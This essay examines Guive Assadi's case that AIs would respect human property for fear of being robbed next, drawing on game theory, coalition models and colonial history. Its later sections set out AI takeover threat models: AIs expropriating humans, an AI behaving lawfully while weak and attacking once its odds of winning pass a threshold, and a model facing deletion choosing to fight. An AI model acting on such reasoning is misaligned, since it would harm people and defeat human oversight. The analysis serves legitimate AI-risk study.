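A bystander may defend an owner he has no dealings with because he fears the robber will come for him next. Guive Assadi bases his case for AI property rights mainly on this fear. Salib and Goldstein's long-run argument depends on AIs continuing to want human labour, but Assadi thinks his own would hold even if people became pure rentiers, living off their assets and supplying no labour.

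### How one robbery could endanger every owner

Guive starts from the claim that secure property is a focal point. People respect what others own because they expect everyone else to, and this doesn't require affection, shared values, equal strength or even trade between them. He also doesn't think humans have an instinct for respecting property. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described hunter-gatherers who expect a successful hunter to give his kill to the group. They mock and shun a hunter who is too stingy, and sometimes murder him. If people learned to respect property without an instinct for it, AIs wouldn't need human instincts to do the same.

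When the powerful take everything from one class of owners, other owners learn that their own titles last only as long as the powerful allow. They then work and invest less, as Russians did under War Communism, so even owners who were never robbed find less to buy.

Guive's remaining premise is that any AI that helped rob humans might belong to the next class of victims. He gives the example of Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor whose poem begins with the Nazis coming for other people. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and accepted discrimination against Jews, but became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. His case shows that persecution can spread further than its supporters expect. However, many other Germans bought Jewish property cheaply and never became targets.

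The robbers could promise to stop after one robbery, but they might struggle to convince anyone. The economist Roger Lagunoff told the American Economic Association that autocrats would like to carry out one massive redistribution to their own elite and respect property from then on. They can't, because without an independent judiciary they have no way to bind themselves to that promise. A coalition of AIs that had just overridden the courts would have the same problem.

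If all these premises hold, an AI that does not care about humans still does better by leaving their property alone. The argument applies only if there are several AIs, because a single AI that could take everything by itself would have nobody to fear.

### Why forty-nine states leave Alaska alone

Guive's main example is Alaska, where property is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any civil war that followed. Guive accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason they don't seize the state is that total expropriation would destroy trust in property and wreck the economy.

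Each person would also gain little. If about 340 million other Americans shared $1 trillion, each would get about $3,000. American households own well over $150 trillion, so the average gain would be less than 1% of what they already have. Even a slight increase in the risk to their own homes and savings would outweigh that gain.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Daniel Filan points out that he is in much the same position as an Alaskan, so if Alaskans' property were seized, he could easily imagine being next. Alaskans would also fight back. Both of these reasons not to seize property would protect people much less if AIs were far smarter than people and did all the useful work.

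A closer comparison would be an Alaska that owned half the country's wealth and produced nothing anyone else wanted. Other Americans would double their wealth by seizing Alaska's, and would lose no useful workers.

### How much fear it takes

Suppose the victims own a share s of all wealth, and the takers own equal parts of the rest and divide the proceeds equally. Each taker's wealth then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If each taker was safe before but now has a chance q of later losing everything, its expected wealth is (1 − q)/(1 − s) times its starting wealth, so taking raises its expected wealth whenever q is less than s.

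The fear of being the next target protects the weak less when they own more. If they own 10% of everything, taking it benefits the takers unless it raises each taker's chance of later losing everything by more than 10 percentage points. If they own 50%, the increase has to be more than 50 points to outweigh the gain.

Even a small risk can be enough if it recurs every year. The last column of the table shows what yearly chance of losing everything would cancel the gain for an agent with a yearly discount factor δ of 0.95. That chance is s(1 − δ)/(δ(1 − s)).

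| Victims' share of all wealth | Total risk that cancels the gain | Yearly risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% |

Humans own nearly everything today, which puts them in the last row of the table or beyond it. Guive told Filan that he expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, because AIs will earn higher wages and invest the money. Fear would then protect people much better than it does now, but only if they had kept their property while their share was still large.

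Delay weakens the fear. If no loss could come for 20 years, an agent with a δ of 0.95 would value all its income after that date at only 36% of the total. With s at 10%, the chance of a later loss would have to be about 28% to deter the agent. With s at 50%, even the certainty of losing everything in 20 years wouldn't deter it.

An agent that dislikes risk is easier to deter. If it values wealth at its square root and the loss could come immediately, the thresholds fall from 10% to about 5% and from 50% to about 29%. Lost production lowers the thresholds too. With s at 10%, the takers would gain nothing from a robbery that permanently shrank the economy by a tenth, even if nobody ever robbed them.

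### Who takes a robbery as a warning

These thresholds show how much fear a robbery would have to cause. Foreign investment offers some evidence of how much it would actually cause, because governments often break their contracts with one foreign firm while other firms watch.

Rachel Wellhausen reports in *The Shield of Nationality* (2015) that governments nationalised at least 150 foreign investments between 1990 and 2013, and that foreign investors publicly sued them well over 550 times. Yet by 2010 foreign firms had $6.6 trillion invested in emerging economies. She found that when a government breaks a contract with a foreign firm, other firms from the same home country tend to treat it as a warning and either fight or leave, while firms from other countries mostly seem indifferent.

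Firms from one country depend on the same treaties and diplomats, so a threat to one is evidence of the risk to the others. Firms in the same industry have less reason to defend one another, since one may gain when a competitor loses a contract.

In 2009, a fire at a Russian-owned casino in Ukraine killed nine people, and the government closed every gambling business in the country. A day later almost half the casinos were open again, including the Russian firm's other branches. The Estonian company Olympic, which owned 24 casinos, couldn't legally reopen. After 27 days it decided to sell up and claimed about $28 million in lost profits and damages. Russian owners who saw this had little reason to think they would be next.

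Foreign firms can leave a country or ask their own government for help, and most of these disputes involved one firm's contract rather than the rights of a whole class. Other owners would probably be more alarmed if AIs expropriated all of humanity. But Wellhausen's evidence counts against the idea that every robbery frightens every owner. AIs would take the expropriation of humanity as a warning only if they thought they faced the same risks as humans.

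Seizing property can even reassure some onlookers. Albertus and Menaldo (2012), in *If You're Against Them You're With Us*, study dictators whose backers worry that they will ally with the old elite. A dictator who expropriates that elite makes an enemy of it, so his backers can be more confident that he will keep needing them. In *A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation*, the appendix to their article, this works only if expropriation is easy enough for a loyal dictator to attempt. If it is too difficult, even loyal dictators hold back, and the backers can't tell them from disloyal ones. An AI that robbed humans might similarly convince its AI allies that it would never side with humans against them.

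### Robbing only the useless

On AXRP, Guive imagines a future with humans at the bottom and three kinds of AI above them, each more capable than the last. He expects that if humans were robbed, the least capable AIs would fear being next. Filan's main objection is that AIs could adopt a rule of robbing only those who produce nothing. He says the least capable AIs would still do useful work, so the rule wouldn't allow robbing them.

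Guive argues that a rule of seizing property from those who have become obsolete will one day threaten the AIs that helped to rob humans. Better AIs will make the weakest ones obsolete, and those will still own whatever they have saved, just as the humans did. The rule would also be bad for any AI that wanted to work for a while and then enjoy its wealth, although Guive doesn't know whether AIs would want to retire.

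How well this reply works depends on how soon an AI expects to become obsolete. Suppose it is sure that under the rule it will lose everything it owns when it becomes obsolete, and that it would otherwise have kept its property. If δ is 0.95 a year and the AI has two years left, it gains by robbing humans only if humans own more than 90% of all wealth. With 20 years left the threshold falls to 36%, and with 50 years left to 8%. Rapid progress therefore makes Guive's argument stronger. But an AI that sees obsolescence coming could spend its money first, or give it to a newer system with the same goals, and would then have less to fear.

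Guive himself raises the possibility that AIs could avoid obsolescence through upgrades, and asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to improve. Developers can record how they trained a system, look at all its artificial neurons and design it with later changes in mind, whereas evolution didn't design the brain for upgrades. Guive suggests that a digital copy of a human brain would have similar advantages. Filan agrees that such a copy would still be human, but its design would still come from evolution. If AIs could keep up with progress and humans couldn't, AIs could take property from those who were no longer useful without expecting to become useless themselves.

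Progress might also stop. Filan imagines AIs that already get as much as possible out of every atom. Guive replies that social changes could still put them out of work, much as one children's fad replaces another. But his argument requires AIs to keep expecting successors. If everyone knew which generation would be the last, that generation could rob the others without fear. The generation before it would then lose its reason for restraint, and so would each earlier one, as happened with the neighbours who knew the last day of their game.

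Filan also doubts that people behave as this argument predicts. Someone who expects AIs to treat humans as humans treat pigs might stop eating pigs, to set a better example. His impression is that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general population, but that most still eat meat. Guive responds that most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, while AIs will know they will have successors. He adds that animals don't respect each other's lives, so they aren't part of any mutual arrangement. Filan's impression isn't strong evidence, since one person's diet is unlikely to affect how a future AI behaves, but it is a reminder that agents can foresee stronger successors and still not change how they treat the weak.

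### What the strongest AIs would have to fear

Some AIs might be so capable that they never expect to become obsolete. Filan supposes that these make up 60% of the workforce, weaker AIs make up 40%, and humans do no work. Guive thinks the strongest AIs might still not take humans' property, because the weaker AIs could respond by going on strike or demanding higher wages.

Suppose the weaker AIs earn 30 a year in total, and want 20% more to make up for the new risk to their savings. The strongest AIs would have to pay them an extra 6 a year. Robbing humans would still be worthwhile if human property yielded more than 6 a year, so this threat also deters robbery best when humans own little.

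The strongest AIs could also get rid of the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Guive replies that the weaker AIs could destroy those computers first, which is easier than making land useless. He adds that small models may always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the strongest AIs would end up having to build more of them. Filan thinks owners would protect valuable computers better, and both consider the question open.

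Filan also worries that one AI's mistake could set off a chain reaction. Even if robbing humans is never rational, each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying it anyway. If 100 AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is 39%. With 1,000 AIs, it is over 99%. If one succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back. Guive finds this somewhat concerning, but suggests that AIs might police each other to protect the system they all rely on. Having more AIs would then increase the number of potential police as well as the number of attempts.

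Guive guesses that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement is roughly 5% to 10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one AI, or a tightly coordinated group, rapidly overtakes everyone else.

### When expelling one member unsettles the rest

*Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, offers a more exact way to test the fear of being next. It models groups in which nobody can make binding promises. Any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can permanently expel the others. Those who remain divide the resources in proportion to their power, so everyone prefers to be in a smaller group, as long as they aren't expelled later. A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup has both the power and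 the incentive to expel the rest.

Suppose three AIs have strengths of 100, 110 and 120. Any two could expel the third. But if the AIs with 100 and 110 expelled the one with 120, the AI with 110 could then expel the one with 100 and keep everything. The AI with 100 can foresee this, so it refuses to join. The weaker partner in every pair would be next, so all three are safe.

A fourth AI of similar strength is not safe, because the other three know that a group of three is stable and can expel it without fear of being expelled next. The table extends this reasoning to groups whose members are nearly equal in strength.

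| Members | Self-enforcing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | The stronger member can expel the weaker |
| 3 | Yes | Two can expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be next |
| 4 | No | Three can expel the fourth and are then stable |
| 5 | No | Three hold a majority and are then stable |
| 6 | No | The strongest three hold just over half of the power and are then stable |
| 7 | Yes | Three are too weak to expel four, and groups of four, five or six would not last |

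Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin prove that, in general, the stable group sizes under majority rule are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. The fear of being next can therefore protect every member of a group, but that protection may end when a single member joins or leaves.

The fear of being the next target also protects members of a group only if they look ahead correctly. In the 1920s, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev helped Stalin to sideline Trotsky. Stalin then defeated them with the help of Nikolai Bukharin, and turned on Bukharin soon afterwards. He eventually had all four killed. They were fighting over power rather than property, but each of Stalin's allies had good reason to fear being next and helped him anyway.

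If a member with a strength of 1 joins the AIs with 100, 110 and 120, the three strong AIs hold 330 of the 331 units of power and can easily expel it. Expelling it leaves their own strengths unchanged, and each is exactly as safe as before. In the earlier threshold, q is therefore zero, so the strong AIs gain by robbing the weak member however little it owns.

This undermines Guive's premise that robbing one class makes every other owner less secure. In the model, an AI's safety depends on who could expel whom, not on a general respect for property. Another weak member, with a strength of 2, would have good reason to worry but couldn't stop the other three.

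Guive's point about obsolescence could restore the premise. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's basic model keeps each member's strength fixed. Suppose instead that each strong AI has a 20% chance of later becoming as weak as the newcomer. If the group routinely expels its weakest members, q is then 20% rather than zero. Ignoring any delay, each strong AI would do better by sparing the newcomer as long as the newcomer owned less than 20% of all wealth. However, sparing the newcomer helps an AI only if those in power later treat it as a precedent. They might instead conclude that the rule has only ever protected the strong, which is one of several other places where AIs could draw the line.

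A little more power could also save the weak member. Suppose its strength is 15 instead of 1. The AIs with 100 and 110 can now join it and expel the strongest AI, which loses everything, since the three have 225 against its 120. The AIs with 100 and 110 each get a larger share than they would in a group with the strongest AI. The AI with 110 might then want to expel the weak member too, but it would need help from the AI with 100, which would be the next target. The weak member survives because its strength of 15 is more than the gap of 10 between its partners.

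## Whether the strong could keep property law and leave out the weak

In the coalition model, nobody needs a member with a strength of 1 as an ally or fears it as an enemy. A whole species could be in the same position. In the section "Of Justice" of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined creatures that live among humans and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist or make anyone regret mistreating them.

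Hume concluded that humanity would require us to treat creatures that could never retaliate gently, but that justice wouldn't restrain us. They couldn't own anything, and would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. He thought that people have property rules only because the rules are useful. If everyone had more than enough of everything, nobody would bother with ownership, and in a famine or a shipwreck people would ignore it. By the same reasoning, humans would still need property rules among themselves, but would gain nothing by extending them to these creatures.

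In *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), the philosopher Brian Barry objects that this is a poor account of justice, because a deal that benefits both sides may still look wrong to an impartial judge. But he thinks it explains very well when people actually hold back, citing the near-extermination of native peoples by European settlers in North America and Australia. His objection therefore supports the moral claims of the weak, but it doesn't show that the strong have a selfish reason to respect them.

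Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* (1980) points to a gap in the prediction. Children can have rights under laws that adults make, even though they couldn't enforce those laws themselves. Baier suggests reading Hume as saying only that the weak can't count on the rules to cover them. On this reading, the weak creatures Hume imagines could own property if some of the strong had a reason to want them to, as parents do for their children.

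Zagorac (2015) argues in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that gentle treatment is a poor substitute for rights because it leaves the strong to decide how much to help and which interests matter. She discusses an example by Michael Ridge in which space travellers find a less advanced people on a doomed planet. The inhabitants understand the danger and still refuse to leave, so the travellers move them by force for their own good. A kindly AI might take people's homes for the same reason.

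### Why the boundary has to be easy to see

Hume also considered giving the most property to the most virtuous people. He rejected the idea because virtue is hard to judge and everyone overrates their own, so people would never agree on who should own what. It is much easier to see who already has something.

In the 1970s the biologist John Maynard Smith helped to show that animals could settle disputes by a rule this simple. Suppose two equally strong animals want a territory worth 4, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that costs it 10. If both fight, each can expect (4 − 10)/2, or −3. If neither is willing to fight, each gets 2 on average. Now suppose most animals fight for a territory if they were there first and retreat if they came second. An animal that is first half the time can compare three ways of dealing with them:

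| Strategy | When first | When second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight only when first | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always fight | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Never fight | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The rule that newcomers give way to owners is stable because no animal gains by abandoning it. The opposite rule, in which owners always give way to newcomers, is just as stable in this model. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* notes that the opposite rule is almost absent in nature, so the model can't explain by itself why animals favour the owner. One possible reason is that owners value the territory more.

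The evidence from real animals is mixed. Male speckled wood butterflies wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. *Game theory in biology* describes an experiment in which a researcher caught the owner of a patch and released him once another male had moved in. The new owner won every time. But in later field observations, an owner who returned after an absence usually drove the newcomer out.

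The convention also depends on both sides having something to lose. If the second animal could always win without getting hurt, it would get 4 by fighting and 0 by retreating, so it would fight, which illustrates Hume's point. Animals can also respect ownership by their own kind but not by other species. A robin may keep out of another robin's territory, but it still eats the worms in its own.

A boundary that excluded humans would work best for AIs if every AI could recognise it and none expected to be excluded itself. People have long maintained boundaries like this. Under English common law, marriage gave a husband his wife's movable goods and control of her land. This rule lasted for centuries without making men's own property insecure, presumably because men did not expect it to be applied to them.

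Hume thought that women could usually break up the "confederacy" of men by charm. Rich fathers were a more reliable source of protection. They didn't want their sons-in-law to take the family's money, so they put property in trust for their daughters, and English courts enforced these trusts long before Parliament gave all wives full property rights in 1882. Some of the strong thus protected the property of the weak because they had a stake in it.

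### Rights for the best coordinators, or for all AIs

One rival boundary Guive considers would give property rights only to agents with superhuman skill at working together. He expects AIs to vary widely in this skill, which would make the boundary hard to use. It has the same problem as Hume's rule about virtue, since every AI would want the cut-off to be just below itself. AIs near the cut-off would also have to worry about others moving it.

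In the AXRP interview, Filan suggests that AIs might gain an ability as far beyond us as language is beyond ants, such as running accurate simulations of one another. Guive agrees this would be useful, since he would like to see how a possible business partner behaved in a thousand simulated situations. But he thinks AIs could simulate people too, by copying a human brain or training a model on data about someone. If simulating people took much more effort than simulating AIs, that might be a reason not to hire people, but he doesn't think it would be a reason to take their property.

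He also expects that some AIs won't make any such leap but will still do useful work, so denying property rights to everyone who hasn't made it would threaten those AIs too. This argument fails if every AI makes the leap and no human does.

The boundary between AIs and humans is simpler, because every AI is on the same side of it and stays there even after becoming obsolete. Guive replies that the world contains countless natural divisions and most never lead to war, let alone to wars of extermination. He thinks such wars usually come from irrational ideology, or from groups that feel they must carry out a threat to stay credible. He also doesn't find today's AIs alien, and thinks the values of most leading models are much closer to his own than the average person's are.

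These are reasons to doubt that AIs would attack humans out of hatred, but not that they would take an easy gain. English husbands, for example, could take their wives' property without hating them.

Guive also argues that denying AIs rights would itself make the boundary more obvious, because slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people. After a slave revolt won Haiti independence from France, Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804. The constitution of 1805 barred white men from owning property, but made exceptions for some Germans and Poles. Many of the Poles had come with the French army and changed sides. Slavery had made the boundary obvious, as Guive would predict, but the exceptions suggest that loyalty could still matter more than colour.

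But Haiti also shows that a society can expropriate one class and keep property law for everyone else for a long time. Its ban on white, and later foreign, landowners lasted until 1918. In 1825 France sent warships and made Haiti promise the former owners 150 million francs in compensation. If AIs expropriated humans, the humans might have no powerful ally to do this for them.

### Hens, mice and ants

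The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the example of a farmer taking his hens' eggs to illustrate how an AI could rob humans without losing the trust of other AIs.

How much trust an AI would lose by robbing a human depends on what other AIs do. Suppose its trading partners think there is a 10% chance that it would rob them, and then see it rob a human. If 90% of AIs that would rob their partners also rob humans, but only 10% of AIs that wouldn't rob their partners do, their estimate should rise from 10% to 50%. If 90% of both kinds rob humans, it should stay at 10%. Taking eggs doesn't hurt the farmer's reputation because nearly all honest farmers do it. AIs would start out under laws that treat robbing a human as a crime, so the first ones to do it would give much stronger evidence that they would rob their partners than later ones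 would.

A better argument in the supplement is that AIs may not need such clues. If they could inspect each other's minds, they could see directly that a partner would rob humans but never AIs. Humans couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one made to cheat them. Guive expects inspection to remain imperfect, leaving AIs to judge each other partly by past behaviour. The better inspection works, the less an AI's treatment of humans would affect its reputation. But people don't need to understand other owners' minds to hold property alongside them, just as most shareholders own shares in companies whose accounts they couldn't check themselves.

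*If Anyone Builds It* also describes an imaginary city that legally belongs mostly to mice. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it, and the human residents have to obey. The supplement predicts that the humans would soon hold almost all the power, though nobody could say exactly how the arrangement would end.

That prediction seems right, but using mice makes it an easy one, because their decisions are random and obeying them would ruin the city. Human shareholders could let AIs run everything and just collect dividends, which would be much easier for the AIs to tolerate. Mice also can't notice that someone has broken the law, or complain about it.

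Some owners who can't speak for themselves do keep their property. A baby can inherit a house, and a court will protect the inheritance from a dishonest guardian. Animals do less well. Leona Helmsley, a New York hotel owner who died in 2007, left $12 million in trust for her dog, and a judge cut this to $2 million. The dog could not appeal the decision, though $2 million was still more than it could need.

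Grace (2023) thinks it matters a great deal that humans can speak for themselves. She argues that we would trade with ants if we could talk to them, in reply to the common claim that powerful AIs won't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, and she guesses that they would clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth. They could also clear pipes or chase away pests. Even a message as simple as "leave the house and we'll put honey in the garden" would benefit both sides. AIs can already explain to people what they want them to do.

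Grace concedes that humans may one day be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us. Someone with no skills can still sometimes help by getting out of the way, but that may not be worth much.

Being able to talk and bargain is also not enough to secure property without legal standing. Enslaved people in the United States could do both as well as their owners. Some paid their owners for their freedom in instalments, but an owner could usually keep the money and break the promise because courts rarely enforced a slave's contract.

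### Why Amazon leaves the ice-cream seller alone

Guive compares a man selling ice cream on a beach with Amazon, which coordinates hundreds of thousands of people using software and legal structures that the man may never understand. Yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. In the AXRP interview, Guive says that people can trade in whatever ways they understand, even if others use more complicated ones, as long as both sides began in the same system of property rights.

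The comparison shows that a large gap in sophistication doesn't have to lead to theft. But Amazon also has no army, and the police are stronger than its security guards. If Amazon could defeat every police force, the man's understanding of ice-cream sales might not protect him much. The example therefore supports shared law only while somebody can enforce it against the stronger side.

Amazon's managers and shareholders own their homes and savings under the same rules as people with much less power. Sharing those rules can matter even when the strong act legally. In 2005 the US Supreme Court let the city of New London, Connecticut, take Susette Kelo's house for a redevelopment near a new Pfizer research centre. The city had to pay her, so this wasn't seizure in the sense used here, but it alarmed homeowners around the country, and more than 40 states then changed their laws on such takings.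 Millions of homeowners had no obvious reason to think they were different from Kelo. Every AI would know that it was not a human, so AIs might not be alarmed in the same way if humans lost their property.

### Tasmania and New Zealand

Guive argues that conquerors rarely take everything. In the AXRP interview, he says the Mongols planned to turn conquered parts of China into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the inhabitants instead. Britain let many Indian princes keep their lands. But the Mongols wanted taxes and the British wanted help governing India, whereas AIs might have no such use for humans.

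The hardest case for Guive is the colonisation of Tasmania, which he calls the most plausible example he knows of a total expropriation that was clearly in the takers' interest. In his account, rising seas had cut the Aboriginal Tasmanians off from mainland Australia for about 12,000 years, and they had lost much of their technology, possibly including the ability to make fire. He says the Europeans had no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. The Europeans killed many of the inhabitants in a short war and exiled the rest.

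Historians and archaeologists dispute parts of this, including the claim about fire, and the claim about negotiation is probably wrong. The British settled the island in 1803, and by the late 1820s their sheep farms covered much of the best hunting land. The war that followed killed more than 200 colonists and probably at least 600 Aboriginal people. In 1830 the governor, George Arthur, sent about 2,200 men in a long line across the settled districts, and they captured two people. He had more success with George Augustus Robinson, who travelled with Aboriginal guides and persuaded the surviving groups to stop fighting.

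In *Fate of a Free People* (1995), the historian Henry Reynolds argued that this was a negotiated peace. The colonial government sent about 200 people to Flinders Island, where most of them died, many from lung disease. In 1846 eight of the survivors petitioned Queen Victoria. They wrote that they had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur and had kept their side of it.

Aboriginal Tasmanians could talk, fight and bargain, but no court would hold the other side to a bargain. British law counted them as subjects, yet they couldn't testify because they couldn't swear a Christian oath. The government treated their land as its own and granted it to settlers. This doesn't seem to have made the settlers doubt their own titles, and their wool exports grew quickly. This case fits Hume's prediction better than Guive's.

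Guive thinks humans would be safer than the Tasmanians because the gap in ability would start out narrower and because humans and AIs would already share a property system. New Zealand is a partial test of the second reason. The English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840, promised Māori undisturbed possession of their lands. Māori sold food to the settlers, owned land and could go to court.

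In 1860 Māori still held about 80% of New Zealand's North Island. By 1910 they held about 27%. They sold much of the land they lost, but the settlers' parliament had also changed the rules. An 1863 law let the government confiscate land from tribes it considered rebels, and the government took land from some loyal tribes too. From 1865 a special court converted tribal land into individual titles, which were much easier for settlers to buy.

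Sharing a legal system did make some difference to Māori. They kept part of their land, and since the 1990s many tribes have used the treaty to win compensation. The table compares Māori with the other weaker parties.

| Weaker party | Can talk and bargain | Can own property under the same law | Can sue | What happens to its property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hens and ants | No | No | No | The strong take what they want |
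| Mice in the imagined city | No | On paper | Only if a human acts for them | They would probably lose nearly all of it |
| Enslaved Americans | Yes | No | Rarely | Their owners could take it |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Yes | Not their own land | No | They lost the whole island |
| Māori | Yes | Yes | Yes | They lost most of their land over decades |
| Ice-cream seller | Yes | Yes | Yes | He keeps it |
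| Humans today | Yes | Yes | Yes | They own nearly everything |

Humans today have far more in common with the ice-cream seller than with hens or mice. But Māori had the same legal abilities as the seller and still lost most of their land. The settlers controlled parliament and had few reasons of their own to defend Māori land titles.

### Whether mixing humans and AIs would help

The dispute is therefore about how easily AIs could single out human property and whether any of them would lose by taking it. Guive thinks expropriation is most likely if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society. He is more hopeful if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that also include humans.

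Dwarkesh expects that kind of mixing, and imagines thousands of firms gradually becoming hybrids of human and AI workers. He expects AIs that work within human law to outcompete any that go off on their own, because renting from humans is faster than starting afresh. He thinks people should give AIs a stake in the existing system by honouring contracts with them and not making the rules too onerous. He also notes that law can adapt to great change, since a government founded in the eighteenth century still governs Apple.

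He compares humans in this future to American retirees. Workers on six-figure salaries give roughly 20% of their income to old people they have never met, because paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating. They might leave if the rate were 99%. The comparison shows that the strong may accept a moderate burden without caring about those who benefit. But retirees are also protected because workers expect to grow old and because retirees vote in large numbers. A reader adds in a comment below the essay that governments depend on human workers for their power, but wouldn't if AIs did the work.

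Mixed ownership can also give AIs a reason to rob humans. Suppose a company is worth 100, and AIs own 70% of the shares while humans own 30%. If the AIs cancelled the humans' shares, their own stake would rise from 70 to 100 without any damage to the company's machines. Loans can instead give AIs a reason to protect human property. Suppose humans own houses worth 100 and owe AI lenders 60 on them. If other AIs took the houses and ignored the loans, the lenders would lose 60, so they would have good reason to resist. If those AIs honoured the loans, they would gain only 40. AIs are therefore more likely to defend human property if they have lent against it, or earn wages or rent from it, than if they only own shares alongside humans.

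Governments have separated shareholders in this way before. During the First World War, the United States confiscated property belonging to Germans, including most of the shares in the drug company Merck's American branch. George Merck, who ran the branch and had become an American citizen, kept his own shares. The government auctioned the German ones in 1919, and he and his partners bought them. Other American owners had little reason to fear being next, because the records showed who was German. A public register of which owners were AIs could likewise make it easier to confiscate humans' property while leaving AIs' property alone.

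The strong would find it harder to leave the weak out of property law if AIs of very different abilities used the same courts as humans. Weak AIs would then rely on many of the rules that protect human owners, and could object when the strongest AIs tried to change them. But the strongest AIs might settle their own disputes privately by inspecting each other. They would then lose less if the public courts stopped working.

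Humans might also hold property through AIs. In 1913 California barred Japanese immigrants from owning farmland, and many put farms in the names of their American-born children, who were citizens. The state tightened the law in 1920, but families kept finding ways around it. If AIs had legal standing, people could ask them to hold land or shares on their behalf. To enforce a ban on human ownership, AIs would then have to investigate each other's holdings, and even AIs that held nothing for humans might object. But holding property this way would work only if the AIs were loyal to the humans they held it for.

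## What happens when the balance of power is moving

When Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, there were roughly 80,000 Māori in New Zealand and about 2,000 settlers. For years the colonial government mostly bought land instead of taking it. By 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori, and a law allowing confiscation followed five years later. An AI that gains from property and contracts today might also stop respecting them once it is strong enough.

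### What good behaviour tells us about an AI

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AIs with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and gather resources, since both would help them achieve it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that these drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it, because it is less likely to win and has less reason to try. Its decision depends on how much it expects to get from cooperating, compared with a successful or a failed attack.

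Suppose an AI values total control at 100, defeat at 0 and life under the law at 30. It will attack once its chance of winning is above 30%. While that chance is 10%, it pays its debts and keeps its contracts, but so does an AI that would never attack. People therefore learn very little from years of honest dealing about which kind of AI they have. The AI may be doing whatever is best for it each year, without any hidden plan, and the best choice changes as it grows stronger.

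Shulman suggests building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy. If life under the law were worth 90 to the AI in this example, it wouldn't attack until its chance of winning passed 90%. He also suggests that humans could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it would get from a successful attack. But both sides have to believe that the commitment will last, which is difficult when one of them is gaining power.

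### Why the weakening side may attack first

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a large, rapid change in power can cause a war even if both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose two sides share an income of 1 in each period. With a discount factor of 0.9, this income is worth 10. The winner of a war would get all future income, but the war would permanently destroy 10% of it, so winning is worth 9. At even odds, each side expects 4.5 from fighting now.

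Now suppose one side's chance of winning will jump to 95% in the next period. To keep the peace until then, it can offer its opponent at most this period's entire income, which is 1. After the jump, it has to give its opponent only what the opponent would expect from a war, which is 5% of 9, or 0.45. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.45, or about 1.4, to the weakening side, so it fights now.

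If the rising side's chance of winning will be only 52%, waiting can be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 0.48 × 9, or about 4.9. Both sides can then do better with a deal. The largest jump J that still allows peace makes waiting worth exactly as much as fighting:

1 + 0.9 × 9 × (0.5 − J) = 4.5

This gives a J of about 0.07, or 7 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the weaker side gets only its war value after the jump. Powell instead lets the weakening side make the offers, so that side keeps the income that a war would have destroyed. The limit then rises to about 18 points. The table shows how both limits depend on patience.

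| Discount factor δ | Largest peaceful jump if the weaker side later gets only its war value | Largest peaceful jump if it also keeps what war would destroy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 points | 26 points |
| 0.9 | 7 points | 18 points |
| 0.95 | 3 points | 14 points |
| 0.99 | 0.6 points | 12 points |

Patience helped the neighbours with the warehouses keep the peace, but here it makes war more likely, because a patient side cares more about the years after the balance of power jumps.

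Both sides would be better off if the rising one could credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that states can't rely on such a promise, because both know it will be worthless once the rising state dominates. The weakening state may then start a preventive war, attacking now to avoid facing a stronger rival later.

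If AIs are gaining on humans, this reasoning gives humans a motive to attack first. Goldstein points out that the AIs could foresee this and attack earlier. Powell finds that an advantage to striking first causes the same problem, because a side that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike. If war destroys 10% of everything and whichever side attacks first wins 60% of the time, each side expects 54% of the total from attacking first, and no division can give both sides that much.

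An individual AI might be the weakening side too. Suppose it expects to earn one more period of income, worth 1, and then be deleted and replaced by a newer model. If victory is worth 9, it does better by fighting whenever its chance of winning is above 11%. Legal standing could make it more patient if the law also protected it from deletion, or if it cared about what its savings could achieve after it was gone.

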